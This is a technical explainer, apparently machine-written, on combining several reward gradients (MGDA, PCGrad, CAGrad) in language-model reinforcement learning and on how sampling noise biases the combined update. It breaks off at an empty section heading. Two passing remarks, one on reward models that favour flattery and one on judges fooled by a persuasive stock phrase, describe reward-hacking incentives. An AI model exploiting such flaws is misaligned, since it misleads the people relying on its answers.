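# Bias and noise in multi-gradient methods when the gradients are policy-gradient estimates from sampled text

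## Combining several objectives' gradients, and estimating them from sampled text

Multi-gradient methods aim to improve several objectives together. At each step, they compute one gradient per objective and use a weighted combination of these gradients as the update. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted the idea from operations research to deep neural networks, and researchers have since tried it on language models that learn from several reward functions. In that setting, the gradients cannot be computed exactly, so training uses noisy estimates from a limited number of texts that the model has just generated.

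### Several rewards, one model

A language model with parameters θ gives a probability π_θ(y | x) to each possible completion y of a prompt x. In reinforcement learning the model writes completions, a reward function assigns each one a number, and an optimiser changes θ so that high-reward completions become more likely. K reward functions r_1, …, r_K make K objectives, the expected rewards

J_k(θ) = E( r_k(x, y) ), with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π_θ(· | x).

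Each objective J_k has a gradient g_k = ∇J_k(θ). In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also paired helpfulness with harmlessness, and for mathematics they paired a reward for a correct answer with a reward for using at most 4,000 tokens. Most such training also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Fang and colleagues differentiate that penalty separately and subtract its gradient once, after combining the reward gradients.

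A small step from θ to θ + ηd changes J_k by about η⟨g_k, d⟩, so ⟨g_k, d⟩ is the rate at which direction d improves objective k.

The simplest way to handle K objectives is scalarisation, which fixes weights w_1, …, w_K in advance and maximises the single sum Σ w_k J_k. Its gradient is Σ w_k g_k. Sener and Koltun point out that choosing the weights usually takes a compute-intensive grid search or a heuristic. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a geometric limit. With two objectives, the achievable pairs of expected rewards can be plotted with better values up and to the right. Maximising a weighted sum can reach the parts of the frontier that bulge outward, but if the whole frontier caves inward, every choice of weights leads to one of its two ends.

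Points on that frontier are Pareto optimal, which means that no other parameter setting does at least as well on every objective and better on one. Checking this for a neural network is infeasible, so the theory uses a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary if no direction d has ⟨g_k, d⟩ > 0 for every k, which means that, to first order, no small step improves all objectives at once. Equivalently, some non-negative weights summing to one make Σ w_k g_k equal to zero. If such weights exist, then Σ w_k⟨g_k, d⟩ = 0 for any d, so the rates ⟨g_k, d⟩ cannot all be positive. The other half of the equivalence follows from MGDA, described below. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse can fail when the objectives are not concave, and a language model's expected reward is not concave in its parameters.

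Gradient conflict is a much weaker condition than Pareto stationarity. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two objectives as conflicting when ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ < 0, which means the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. Two gradients at 120 degrees conflict, yet the direction halfway between them improves both objectives. For two non-zero gradients, no such direction exists only when they point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues state that conflict is not harmful by itself, since the average gradient is still the right direction for the average objective. They hypothesize that it hurts when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply.

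### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, which Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the weights afresh at each step. It looks for the direction whose worst rate of improvement is as large as possible:

maximise over d: min_k ⟨g_k, d⟩ − ½‖d‖².

The last term keeps d from growing without limit. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts the length of d to at most one, which gives the same direction with a different length.

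As it stands the problem has one unknown per model parameter, so billions of them. A short argument reduces it to K unknowns. The smallest of K numbers equals the smallest weighted average of them, because an average can never fall below the minimum and putting all the weight on the minimum attains it. Write g_w = Σ w_k g_k, with w ranging over the non-negative weights that sum to one. The problem becomes

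max over d, min over w: ⟨g_w, d⟩ − ½‖d‖².

This expression is concave in d and linear in w, so the maximum and the minimum can trade places. For a fixed w the best d is g_w itself, with value ½‖g_w‖². What remains is

minimise over w: ‖g_w‖².

MGDA's update is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Expanding the squared length gives ‖g_w‖² = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩, so the weights depend on the gradients only through their Gram matrix, the K-by-K table of inner products. For two objectives, this matrix has three distinct entries, regardless of the model's size.

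Why does the shortest vector improve every objective? Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, gives the standard argument from projection. Let d be the shortest average, and move a fraction t of the way from d towards some gradient g_k. The result is still a weighted average of the gradients, and its squared length is

‖d‖² + 2t⟨d, g_k − d⟩ + t²‖g_k − d‖².

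If ⟨d, g_k − d⟩ were negative, a small enough t would give a vector shorter than d, which is impossible. So ⟨g_k, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖² for every k. Either d is non-zero and moving along it improves every objective at a rate of at least ‖d‖², or d is zero and the point is Pareto stationary. This proves the remaining direction of the equivalence above.

The weighted average of the rates, Σ w_k⟨g_k, d⟩, equals ⟨d, d⟩ = ‖d‖². No rate is below ‖d‖², so every objective with a positive weight must improve at exactly that rate. Li and colleagues state this as a theorem and consider it a drawback, because when helpfulness is nearly as good as it will get and harmlessness can still improve a lot, equal progress on both limits the improvement in harmlessness.

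With two objectives the minimisation is a parabola in w_1. Setting its derivative to zero gives the formula in Sener and Koltun:

w_1 = (‖g_2‖² − ⟨g_1, g_2⟩) / ‖g_1 − g_2‖², and w_2 = 1 − w_1,

where any value of w_1 below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. The upper cut-off applies once ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ reaches ‖g_1‖². MGDA then follows g_1 alone, because g_1 already improves objective 2 at least as fast as objective 1.

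The following illustration, with exact gradients and no noise, will serve as a reference point. Let g_1 have norm 1 and g_2 norm 2, and let their inner product be −1, so that the cosine is −1/2 and the angle 120 degrees. Then ‖g_1 − g_2‖² = 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, and

w_1 = (4 + 1)/7 = 5/7, w_2 = 2/7, d = (5/7)g_1 + (2/7)g_2.

Objective 1 improves at rate 5/7 · 1 + 2/7 · (−1) = 3/7. Objective 2 improves at rate 5/7 · (−1) + 2/7 · 4 = 3/7. With the plain average of the two gradients, the rates are 0 and 3/2, so only objective 2, which has the larger gradient, improves to first order.

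The shorter gradient typically receives the larger weight, as it did here. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the weights are inversely proportional to the squared norms. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), a paper on preference training for language models, says this weighting tends to over-prioritise objectives with small gradients. The weighting also makes the update depend on the units of the rewards, which are fairly arbitrary for a learned reward model. If reward 2 in the illustration is halved, both gradients have norm 1, the weights become 1/2 and 1/2, and the direction shifts from g_1 + 0.4g_2 to g_1 + 0.5g_2 in terms of the original gradients. Li and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by a power of its own norm before solving for the weights.

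### PCGrad and CAGrad

PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, leaves the gradients alone unless two of them conflict. If ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ < 0, it replaces g_i by

g_i − (⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / ‖g_j‖²) g_j,

which removes the component of g_i that works against objective j, and it treats g_j in the same way. It then adds or averages the adjusted gradients; with more than two objectives it runs through the others in random order.

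CAGrad, from Liu and colleagues, shares MGDA's goal of raising the worst objective's rate of improvement, but requires the update direction d to stay close to the average gradient g_0, with ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖. The direction is the average gradient when c = 0 and approaches MGDA's as c grows without bound. For c below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average objective, whereas MGDA may stop at any Pareto stationary point.

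Applied to the two gradients of the illustration, and with every update rescaled to length one so that only direction counts, the four rules improve the objectives at these rates:

| Update rule | Rate for objective 1 | Rate for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| PCGrad | 0.33 | 1.31 |
| CAGrad with c = 1/2 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| MGDA | 0.65 | 0.65 |

MGDA necessarily has the best worst case, but as a result makes the slowest progress on objective 2. All of these rules except the plain average use inner products or norms of the gradients to choose a direction, so errors in the gradients affect that choice as well as the vectors being combined.

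### Estimating the gradients from completions

The exact g_k is an average over every completion the model could write. Reinforcement learning replaces it with an average over completions the model did write, and a small identity makes this possible. For a single prompt, J_k is the sum over all y of π_θ(y | x) r_k(x, y). The reward does not depend on θ, so only the probability needs differentiating, and ∇π = π ∇log π. Hence

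g_k = E( r_k(x, y) s(y) ), where s(y) = ∇ log π_θ(y | x).

The vector s(y) is the score of the completion, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. One backward pass computes s(y), since the log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward function doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be anything that returns a number, including a program that checks an answer. This estimator is called REINFORCE. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for treating the whole completion as a single action in this way, because the reward arrives only at the end of the text.

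Multiplying scores by raw rewards adds unnecessary variance to the gradient estimate. If every completion earns between 8 and 10 points, each sampled completion gets a large update that increases its probability, and the useful information is in the small differences between these updates. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline b from the reward reduces the variance without changing the estimate's expected value. The probabilities of all completions sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the expected score is zero. Therefore E( b s(y) ) = 0 for any b that does not depend on y.

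Current practice often takes the baseline from a group of completions to the same prompt. Draw n completions y_1, …, y_n and compare each with the mean of the others:

A_{k,i} = r_k(x, y_i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_k(x, y_j).

This is the advantage of completion i under reward k. Ahmadian and colleagues call the resulting method REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. Leaving out a completion's own reward makes its baseline independent of it, and as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, that keeps the estimator exactly unbiased. For a batch of B completions, made up of several prompts with n completions each, the estimate is

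ĝ_k = (1/B) Σ_i A_{k,i} s(y_i).

Many implementations subtract the mean reward of the whole group, including the sample's own reward. This multiplies every advantage by (n − 1)/n, where n is the group size. With groups of eight, the gradient estimate is seven eighths of its proper length. When all groups are the same size, this factor is the same for every objective, so it doesn't change the angles between the estimates or MGDA's weights.

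In its original form, the widely used algorithm GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This rescales each prompt separately, so the expected value of the estimate is no longer g_k. GRPO and its predecessor PPO also use clipping, which limits how far an update may move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the text. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time on average in their preference-training runs, so for such training the plain estimator is a reasonable model of what the more elaborate algorithms compute.

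With several rewards, generation usually happens once. In the procedure of Fang and colleagues, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, both reward functions score the same responses, and each set of scores yields its own advantages and its own gradient. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes four completions to one prompt. A helpfulness reward gives them 1, 0, 0, 1 and a brevity reward 0, 1, 0, 1. Each completion with reward 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, each with reward 0 has −2/3, and the two estimates are

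ĝ_help = (s_1 − s_2 − s_3 + s_4)/6,
ĝ_brief = (−s_1 + s_2 − s_3 + s_4)/6.

Both estimates combine the same four score vectors and differ only in the signs. A sampling accident, such as an odd fourth completion with a very long score vector, affects both, so the errors in the K estimates are not independent. If all four completions had earned the same brevity reward, every brevity advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to ĝ_brief.

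Sharing the completions saves generation time, though a method that needs separate gradients still runs K backward passes and has to hold K vectors the size of the model. Li and colleagues avoided the memory cost by computing gradients for the last layer only. Scalarisation needs a single pass, since

Σ_k w_k ĝ_k = (1/B) Σ_i ( Σ_k w_k A_{k,i} ) s(y_i),

and the software can add up the weighted advantages before it differentiates anything. With weights fixed in advance, this sum is also an unbiased estimate of the scalarised gradient, however noisy the individual ĝ_k may be. MGDA takes its weights from the Gram matrix of those same noisy estimates, and because the weights are a nonlinear function of them, the combined update is in general biased, as Chen notes, even when every ĝ_k is unbiased.

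## How noisy a policy gradient from sampled completions is

The size of this bias depends on how far the estimates ĝ_k usually are from the true gradients. For a single objective, one number, the noise scale, describes most of what matters about this error. The most careful measurements of the noise scale were made on small simulated robots, and the evidence from language models is more indirect.

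### Variance, bias and noise scale

Take one objective and drop the subscript k. Let ĝ be the estimate from a single completion, μ its expected value, and V = E‖ĝ − μ‖² its variance, summed over all parameters. A batch gradient ĝ_B averages B such estimates. If the completions are independent, its variance is V/B, and its mean squared error has two parts:

E‖ĝ_B − g‖² = ‖μ − g‖² + V/B.

The first part is the squared length of the bias, μ − g, which is the algorithm's average distortion of the gradient. It doesn't depend on B, the number of completions. The second part is sampling noise, which halves whenever B doubles.

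Neither part includes errors in the reward itself. g is the gradient of expected reward under whatever reward function the training uses. If a reward model scores flattery above accuracy, even a perfect estimate of g points towards more flattery.

V alone is hard to interpret, because doubling the reward quadruples it. The noise scale divides it by the squared length of the mean:

ν = V / ‖μ‖².

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, which extends one that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for choosing batch sizes. The unit of ν is completions. When B = ν, the noise in the batch gradient has the same expected squared length as the signal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change ν, so halving reward 2 in the earlier illustration would shift MGDA's weights without changing how reliable reward 2's gradient estimate is.

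Some papers report a signal-to-noise ratio instead. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), on training multi-turn agents, defines a pooled version as the length of the mean gradient divided by the aggregate standard deviation. For a batch of B independent completions, this ratio equals √(B/ν).

### The cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient

Optimisers such as AdamW largely discard the gradient's length, so Wei and colleagues study its direction. A step of fixed length η along the estimated gradient ĝ_B raises the expected reward by about η‖g‖ cos(ĝ_B, g), where g is the exact gradient. A cosine of 0.5 therefore gives half the first-order improvement of an equally long step along g.

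Let c be the cosine between μ and g, which is 1 for any estimator whose mean points along the true gradient. Write ĝ_B = μ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and E‖ε‖² = V/B. The cross term 2⟨μ, ε⟩ averages to zero, so

E‖ĝ_B‖² = ‖μ‖² + V/B = ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B).

The cosine is a ratio N/D, where N = ⟨ĝ_B, g⟩/‖g‖ is the component of the batch gradient along g and D = ‖ĝ_B‖ is its length. N is linear in ĝ_B, so the noise averages out of it and E(N) = c‖μ‖. Replacing D by its root-mean-square value D̄ = ‖μ‖√(1 + ν/B) gives

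E( cos(ĝ_B, g) ) ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

The noise lowers the cosine by adding length in directions unrelated to g.

The only approximation is replacing D with D̄. The exact cosine differs from N/D̄ by cos(ĝ_B, g) · (1 − D/D̄), and Wei and colleagues show that this difference is on average at most the standard deviation of ‖ĝ_B‖² divided by its mean. The formula is therefore accurate when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches, and less reliable when a few unusual completions determine that length.

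For an estimator with c = 1 the formula gives these values:

| Batch size B | Expected cosine to the true gradient |
|---|---|
| ν/100 | 0.10 |
| ν/10 | 0.30 |
| ν | 0.71 |
| 10ν | 0.95 |

In the upper rows, the cosine is roughly √(B/ν), so doubling it takes four times as many completions. In the lower rows, extra completions barely increase the cosine, and for a biased estimator it levels off at c instead of 1.

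### Bias that larger batches leave in place

Some biases don't change the direction of the expected gradient. For example, including a completion's own reward in the group mean only shortens it, which adds bias to the squared error but leaves c at 1.

PPO can lower c with its critic, a second network that predicts the remaining reward at each point in the text. Using the prediction only as a baseline adds no bias. PPO usually also bootstraps, which means it substitutes later predictions for part of the actual outcome. This removes some of the randomness that comes from what the model writes afterwards, so ν typically falls, but the critic's errors enter μ. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, Wei and colleagues found a lower c for every PPO estimator than for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

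Which estimator points closer to g then depends on the batch size. For example, if a critic-based estimator has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and a critic-free one has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, their expected cosines with g are 0.47 and 0.34, respectively, at 256 completions, and 0.79 and 0.94 at 16,384. The cosines are equal near 2,200 completions.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. The best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. They caution that the link between the gradient's direction and the actual update is looser in these runs, because AdamW, token averaging and slightly stale samples also affect the update.

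GRPO's division by the standard deviation also introduces a bias. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by 2 when p = 1/2 and by about 10 when p = 1/100. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, call this a difficulty bias. With large groups, the estimator follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). That average is a reasonable objective, but it differs from the expected reward, which is the average of p.

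The distortion is limited for binary rewards because, as Wei and colleagues note, the standard deviation is at least 0.24 in a group of up to 16 completions with mixed outcomes. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In Pendulum, a pole swing-up task, with 25-step episodes, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations grew from 22 to 657 times the 5th percentile during training. Dividing by the standard deviation then gave start states where rewards barely varied as much weight as the most informative ones, and the scores fell behind. A training run that pairs a binary correctness reward with a continuous score from a reward model would therefore distort its two gradients by different amounts.

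Random rewards can be used to detect estimator bias without knowing g. If the reward is independent of the completion, then E( r s(y) ) = E(r) E( s(y) ) = 0, so the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained language models on such rewards. Reasoning performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, another algorithm that follows the policy gradient, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. Sampling noise was present in all the runs, so it can't by itself explain why performance changed with only some of the algorithms.

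### Errors in the reward

El Mansouri and colleagues model an imperfect answer checker that accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻. The expected observed reward is then ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*, where r* is the true reward. The constant ρ⁺ has no effect on the gradient, but the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ shrinks it.

If both error rates are the same for every prompt, the expected gradient keeps its direction but the estimate gets noisier. For example, if both rates are 10 per cent and the model solves half its problems, the expected gradient shrinks to 0.8 of its length while the variance of the rewards stays the same, so the noise scale rises by a factor of about 1/0.64, or 1.6. A larger batch can make up for this noise, but not for error rates that vary from prompt to prompt, because these change how much each prompt counts.

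Error rates that depend on what the model writes are worse still. El Mansouri and colleagues mention language-model judges that accept wrong solutions containing a persuasive stock phrase. They estimate the two error rates and undo the shrinkage, but they assume that the rates depend only on the prompt, so their correction would still leave an incentive to write the phrase. From here on, g_k is the gradient of the reward as implemented, including any errors in that reward.

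### How the noise scale depends on length

A long completion with a single reward at the end involves many choices and gives only one number to judge them by. Wei and colleagues use a standard argument to limit how much noise this can cause. Take the plain estimator without a baseline, ĝ = r(X_1 + … + X_H), where H is the number of tokens, X_t is the score of token t and r lies between 0 and 1. Given the text before it, each X_t has mean zero, for the same reason that the score of a whole completion does. Hence E⟨X_j, X_t⟩ = 0 whenever j comes before t, and the cross terms disappear:

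E‖X_1 + … + X_H‖² = E‖X_1‖² + … + E‖X_H‖² ≤ CH,

where C is an upper limit on the expected squared length of one token's score. Since r is at most 1, E‖ĝ‖² is also at most CH. Subtracting ‖g‖² and dividing by it gives

ν ≤ CH/‖g‖² − 1.

The right-hand side grows linearly with H, as long as the true gradient does not shrink as completions get longer. If rewards instead accumulate at every step, the standard bound on V grows as H³.

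This is only an upper bound, so the noise scale may barely grow. The proof also does not cover GRPO's group baseline, bootstrapped advantages, or averaging over completions with different numbers of tokens. In the control tasks below, the measured V was between 0.018 and 0.55 times CH.

### Measurements in control tasks

Measuring c and ν requires a good substitute for the true gradient. Wei and colleagues froze policies from training runs in Pendulum and HalfCheetah and ran 8,192 trajectories from each of 256 start states, about two million in all. The policy networks had a few thousand parameters, small enough that the researchers could compute every trajectory's gradient exactly. Two reference gradients computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986.

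They then estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 fresh trajectories and used the formula to predict the expected cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median absolute error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum, although the error in Pendulum reached 0.047 for batches of 16.

The noise scales for GRPO without the standard-deviation division were as follows:

| Steps per trajectory | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
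|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

According to the formula, a batch of 1,024 trajectories in 200-step HalfCheetah has an expected cosine of only 0.45 with the true gradient.

As the horizon grows 40-fold, the noise scale ν grows 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. This looks close to linear overall, but most of the increase comes before 25 steps. From 25 to 200 steps, ν grows only 1.2-fold in Pendulum and 2.1-fold in HalfCheetah, partly because the true gradient's norm also grew. Extrapolating from this table to a completion of several thousand tokens would be unwise.

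Two other findings apply more widely. Without a baseline, the noise scale of the initial Pendulum policy was about 70,000 with five-step trajectories, compared with 10 for GRPO, so most of the noise came from the average reward. The noise scale also rises sharply once training levels off, because the true gradient approaches zero while the variance does not. The table therefore covers only checkpoints from before each run's plateau.

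None of these noise scales comes from a language model. Wei and colleagues measured cosines for Qwen2.5-3B using compressed gradients, but only to check how the number of completions per prompt affects the cosines.

### Evidence from language models

Training logs normally include the length of the gradient, which gives some information about noise. Since E‖ĝ_B‖² = ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B), the length falls as 1/√B with batch size B while noise dominates, and levels off once the signal dominates. On log-log axes, the slope of length against B goes from −0.5 to 0.

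Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for this pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained with GRPO on mathematics. The slope was −0.468 from 512 to 8,192 completions per update, and −0.471 from 256 to 2,048 completions with PPO and a different model. Both curves then flattened. The last doubling of the batch multiplied the median length by 0.823 with GRPO and by 0.905 with PPO, whereas pure noise would have multiplied it by 0.707.

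These figures give a rough, illustrative estimate of ν if we treat the median length as the root-mean-square length. For GRPO, the slope implies a noise scale of about 38,000 completions and the last doubling about 30,000. For PPO, the slope implies about 13,000 and the last doubling about 1,200. The GRPO values agree fairly well, but the PPO values differ by a factor of eleven. The runs with different batch sizes also used different learning rates, so they did not pass through the same policies. The data from Li, Wang and colleagues are good evidence that noise dominates a batch of one or two thousand completions, but they don't determine the size of ν. If ν were 30,000, the gradient estimated from a batch of 1,024 completions would have an expected cosine of 0.18 with the true gradient.

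Repeating a measurement gives more direct evidence of noise. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training problems by how well their gradients align with a validation gradient, computed the alignment scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice, with different random seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 completions per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large, noise accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation among scores at 32 completions and about 21 per cent at 512.

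Another line of work asks where the noise comes from. For P prompts with n completions each and a baseline fixed in advance, the variance of the batch gradient is

V_prompt/P + V_within/(Pn),

where V_prompt is the variance between the gradients of different prompts and V_within the average variance among completions of one prompt. At a fixed total B = Pn this equals (nV_prompt + V_within)/B, so using fewer prompts with more completions each can only add noise. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves this and confirms it by measurement: eight completions per prompt gave a higher variance than one, particularly when the prompts came from several domains. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, found that V_within dominates in their experiments, so that the total number of completions is approximately what counts. Li, Wang and colleagues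 likewise saw similar gradient lengths with groups of 8 and 16 at the same total. The two findings are compatible if V_prompt is real but small for prompts of a single kind.

There is a standard way to measure ν itself. The expected squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns V and ‖μ‖²:

V ≈ (‖ĝ_small‖² − ‖ĝ_big‖²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big).

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applied this to the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using batches of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to stay frozen during the measurement, and the smallest batch with a group baseline is one whole group. There doesn't yet appear to be a language-model counterpart of the HalfCheetah table, with noise scales for stated rewards and completion lengths and a reference gradient to check them against. The published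 evidence supports a noise scale in the thousands or tens of thousands of completions for mathematics, but there is almost no evidence for helpfulness, safety or style.

### Several objectives on the same completions

With K rewards, one batch has K noise scales, and they can be far apart. Consider a safety reward that is 0 for a harmful completion and 1 otherwise, where a fraction p of completions is harmful. Let m be the mean score of the harmful ones, so that the gradient is −pm. Assume that the score has the same mean squared length S in harmful and harmless completions. With the mean reward as the baseline, the squared advantage averages p(1 − p), and

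ν = ((1 − p)/p) · S/‖m‖² − 1.

The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 for p = 1/2 and 99 for p = 1/100. If S/‖m‖² is the same for both rewards, a batch ten times the noise scale of the p = 1/2 reward is only about a tenth of the noise scale of the p = 1/100 reward. The expected cosines are 0.95 and 0.30, respectively. A dense reward, such as one that falls steadily with length, is closer to the p = 1/2 case, because nearly every completion has a reward different from the average and so provides some information.

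The lengths of the true gradients can differ too. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that certain tasks produce much larger gradients than others, which biases joint training towards those tasks. Their tasks came from separate datasets, so the finding does not directly apply to several rewards computed on the same completions.

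Group baselines make the rare-event problem more visible, because a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to that objective's estimate. For a binary reward, all n rewards coincide with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With groups of eight, this happens in less than 1 per cent of groups at p = 1/2 and in 92 per cent at p = 1/100. At the latter rate, a batch of 64 completions has a 53 per cent chance of containing no harmful one, which makes the safety estimate exactly zero. The leave-one-out estimator is still unbiased, because the few groups with mixed rewards make up for the rest on average. But MGDA combines the estimates one batch at a time and picks their shortest weighted average, which is zero whenever one of the estimates is zero.

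Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the usual remedy for groups with uniform outcomes under a single reward, which is to keep generating completions until the outcomes are mixed. They propose replacing the group with a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. This also avoids the noise of a small group's mean. With n completions per group, a leave-one-out baseline raises the variance of the advantage by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 1.14 for groups of eight and 2 for pairs. Generating until outcomes differ is a problem with several rewards, because a group can be uniform for safety but varied for length. Discarding such a group biases the estimate of the length gradient by changing the mix of prompts behind it.

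The errors of the K estimates are also correlated. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, write the variance of one GRPO gradient as the variance of a product, the advantage times the score. Two objectives that share their completions have different advantages A_1 and A_2 and the same score s. For independent completions and baselines fixed in advance, the cross-covariance of their errors is

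E( (ĝ_1 − g_1)(ĝ_2 − g_2)ᵀ ) = (1/B) ( E( A_1 A_2 s sᵀ ) − g_1 g_2ᵀ ).

Summing the diagonal of the matrix in the outer brackets gives a single number,

C_12 = E( A_1 A_2 ‖s‖² ) − ⟨g_1, g_2⟩,

and the measured inner product then has the expected value

E⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩ = ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ + C_12/B.

When the two objectives are the same, C_12 equals the variance V. Group baselines add a term that is smaller by a factor of about n − 1.

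The sign of C_12 depends mostly on whether the two rewards rise and fall together across completions, with more weight on completions whose scores are long. In the earlier example with four completions, the helpfulness and brevity advantages had opposite signs for the first two and equal signs for the last two, so the sum of A_1 A_2 ‖s‖² over the four is

(4/9)(−‖s_1‖² − ‖s_2‖² + ‖s_3‖² + ‖s_4‖²).

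This sum is zero when the scores have equal length. If the odd fourth completion has a score twice as long as the others, the sum is positive and the two estimates look more alike than they would without it.

With one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, C_12 could be positive or negative. It tends to be positive if the model exceeds the limit mostly when it fails to find the answer, because the two rewards then rise together, and negative if longer reasoning produces more correct answers. C_12 is zero when the two gradients are estimated from separate prompts and completions, because their errors are independent.

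## Why noisy gradients bias the combined update

The stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG), which Mercier and colleagues introduced in 2018, solves the same minimisation as MGDA at every step but replaces the true gradients g_k with sampled estimates ĝ_k. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, showed that its update is biased even when every ĝ_k is unbiased. Chen credits both papers with noticing this bias, whereas Liu and Vicente write that Mercier and colleagues missed it and so relied on unnatural assumptions. Tran and Vicente (2026), in *Stochastic block coordinate and function alternation for multi-objective optimization and learning*, cite only Liu and Vicente for it.

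### From unbiased gradients to a biased update

The gradient estimate for objective k is ĝ_k = g_k + ε_k, where g_k is the true gradient and ε_k is the sampling noise in one batch. The argument for the bias starts from the premise that ε_k has mean zero. This holds exactly for REINFORCE and RLOO, but not for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes its estimates average to some other vector μ_k. For GRPO, the rest of the argument holds with μ_k in place of g_k, and the bias it describes is in addition to the estimator's own bias.

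MGDA's weights are a nonlinear function of the gradient estimates. For two objectives, and before the cut-offs at 0 and 1, ŵ_1 = (‖ĝ_2‖² − ⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩) / ‖ĝ_1 − ĝ_2‖², so both the numerator and the denominator contain squared noise. The average of a nonlinear function generally differs from its value at the average input, so E(ŵ_1) generally differs from w_1, the weight from the true gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the bias to this formula.

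The last premise is that the weights and the gradients they multiply come from the same batch. A few odd completions that give ĝ_1 an unusually large norm also lower ŵ_1, so the weight and the gradient are correlated.

Taking the expectation of Σ ŵ_k ĝ_k and subtracting the true MGDA update gives the bias:

E( Σ ŵ_k ĝ_k ) − Σ w_k g_k = Σ ( E(ŵ_k) − w_k ) g_k + Σ E( ŵ_k ε_k ).

The sum containing E(ŵ_k) − w_k is the weight error, which arises because the estimated weights are wrong on average. The sum containing ŵ_k ε_k is the covariance term, which comes from noise shared by the weights and the gradient estimates.

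With scalarisation both sums are zero. The weights are constants, so there is no weight error, and E(w_k ε_k) = w_k E(ε_k) = 0. Noise still makes each step erratic, but the errors have zero mean and average out over many small steps. Computing MGDA's weights from a separate batch would remove the covariance term but leave the weight error.

Liu and Vicente measured the bias in a small simulation. They drew 3,000 vectors around each of two fixed four-dimensional gradients, took 10,000 batches at each of several batch sizes, and computed the lengths of the covariance term and the total bias. Both shrank as the batches grew and vanished when a batch contained all 3,000 vectors. The total bias was smaller than the covariance term alone, so the weight error partly cancelled that term.

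The noise in this simulation was very small. Each vector had a total variance of 0.8, and the two gradients had squared lengths of about 2,330 and 810, so the noise scales were roughly 0.0003 and 0.001 samples. For language models trained on mathematics, indirect evidence suggests a noise scale in the thousands or tens of thousands of completions. The simulation confirms that the bias exists, but it can't be used to estimate how large the bias is for those models.

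### Noise in the Gram matrix

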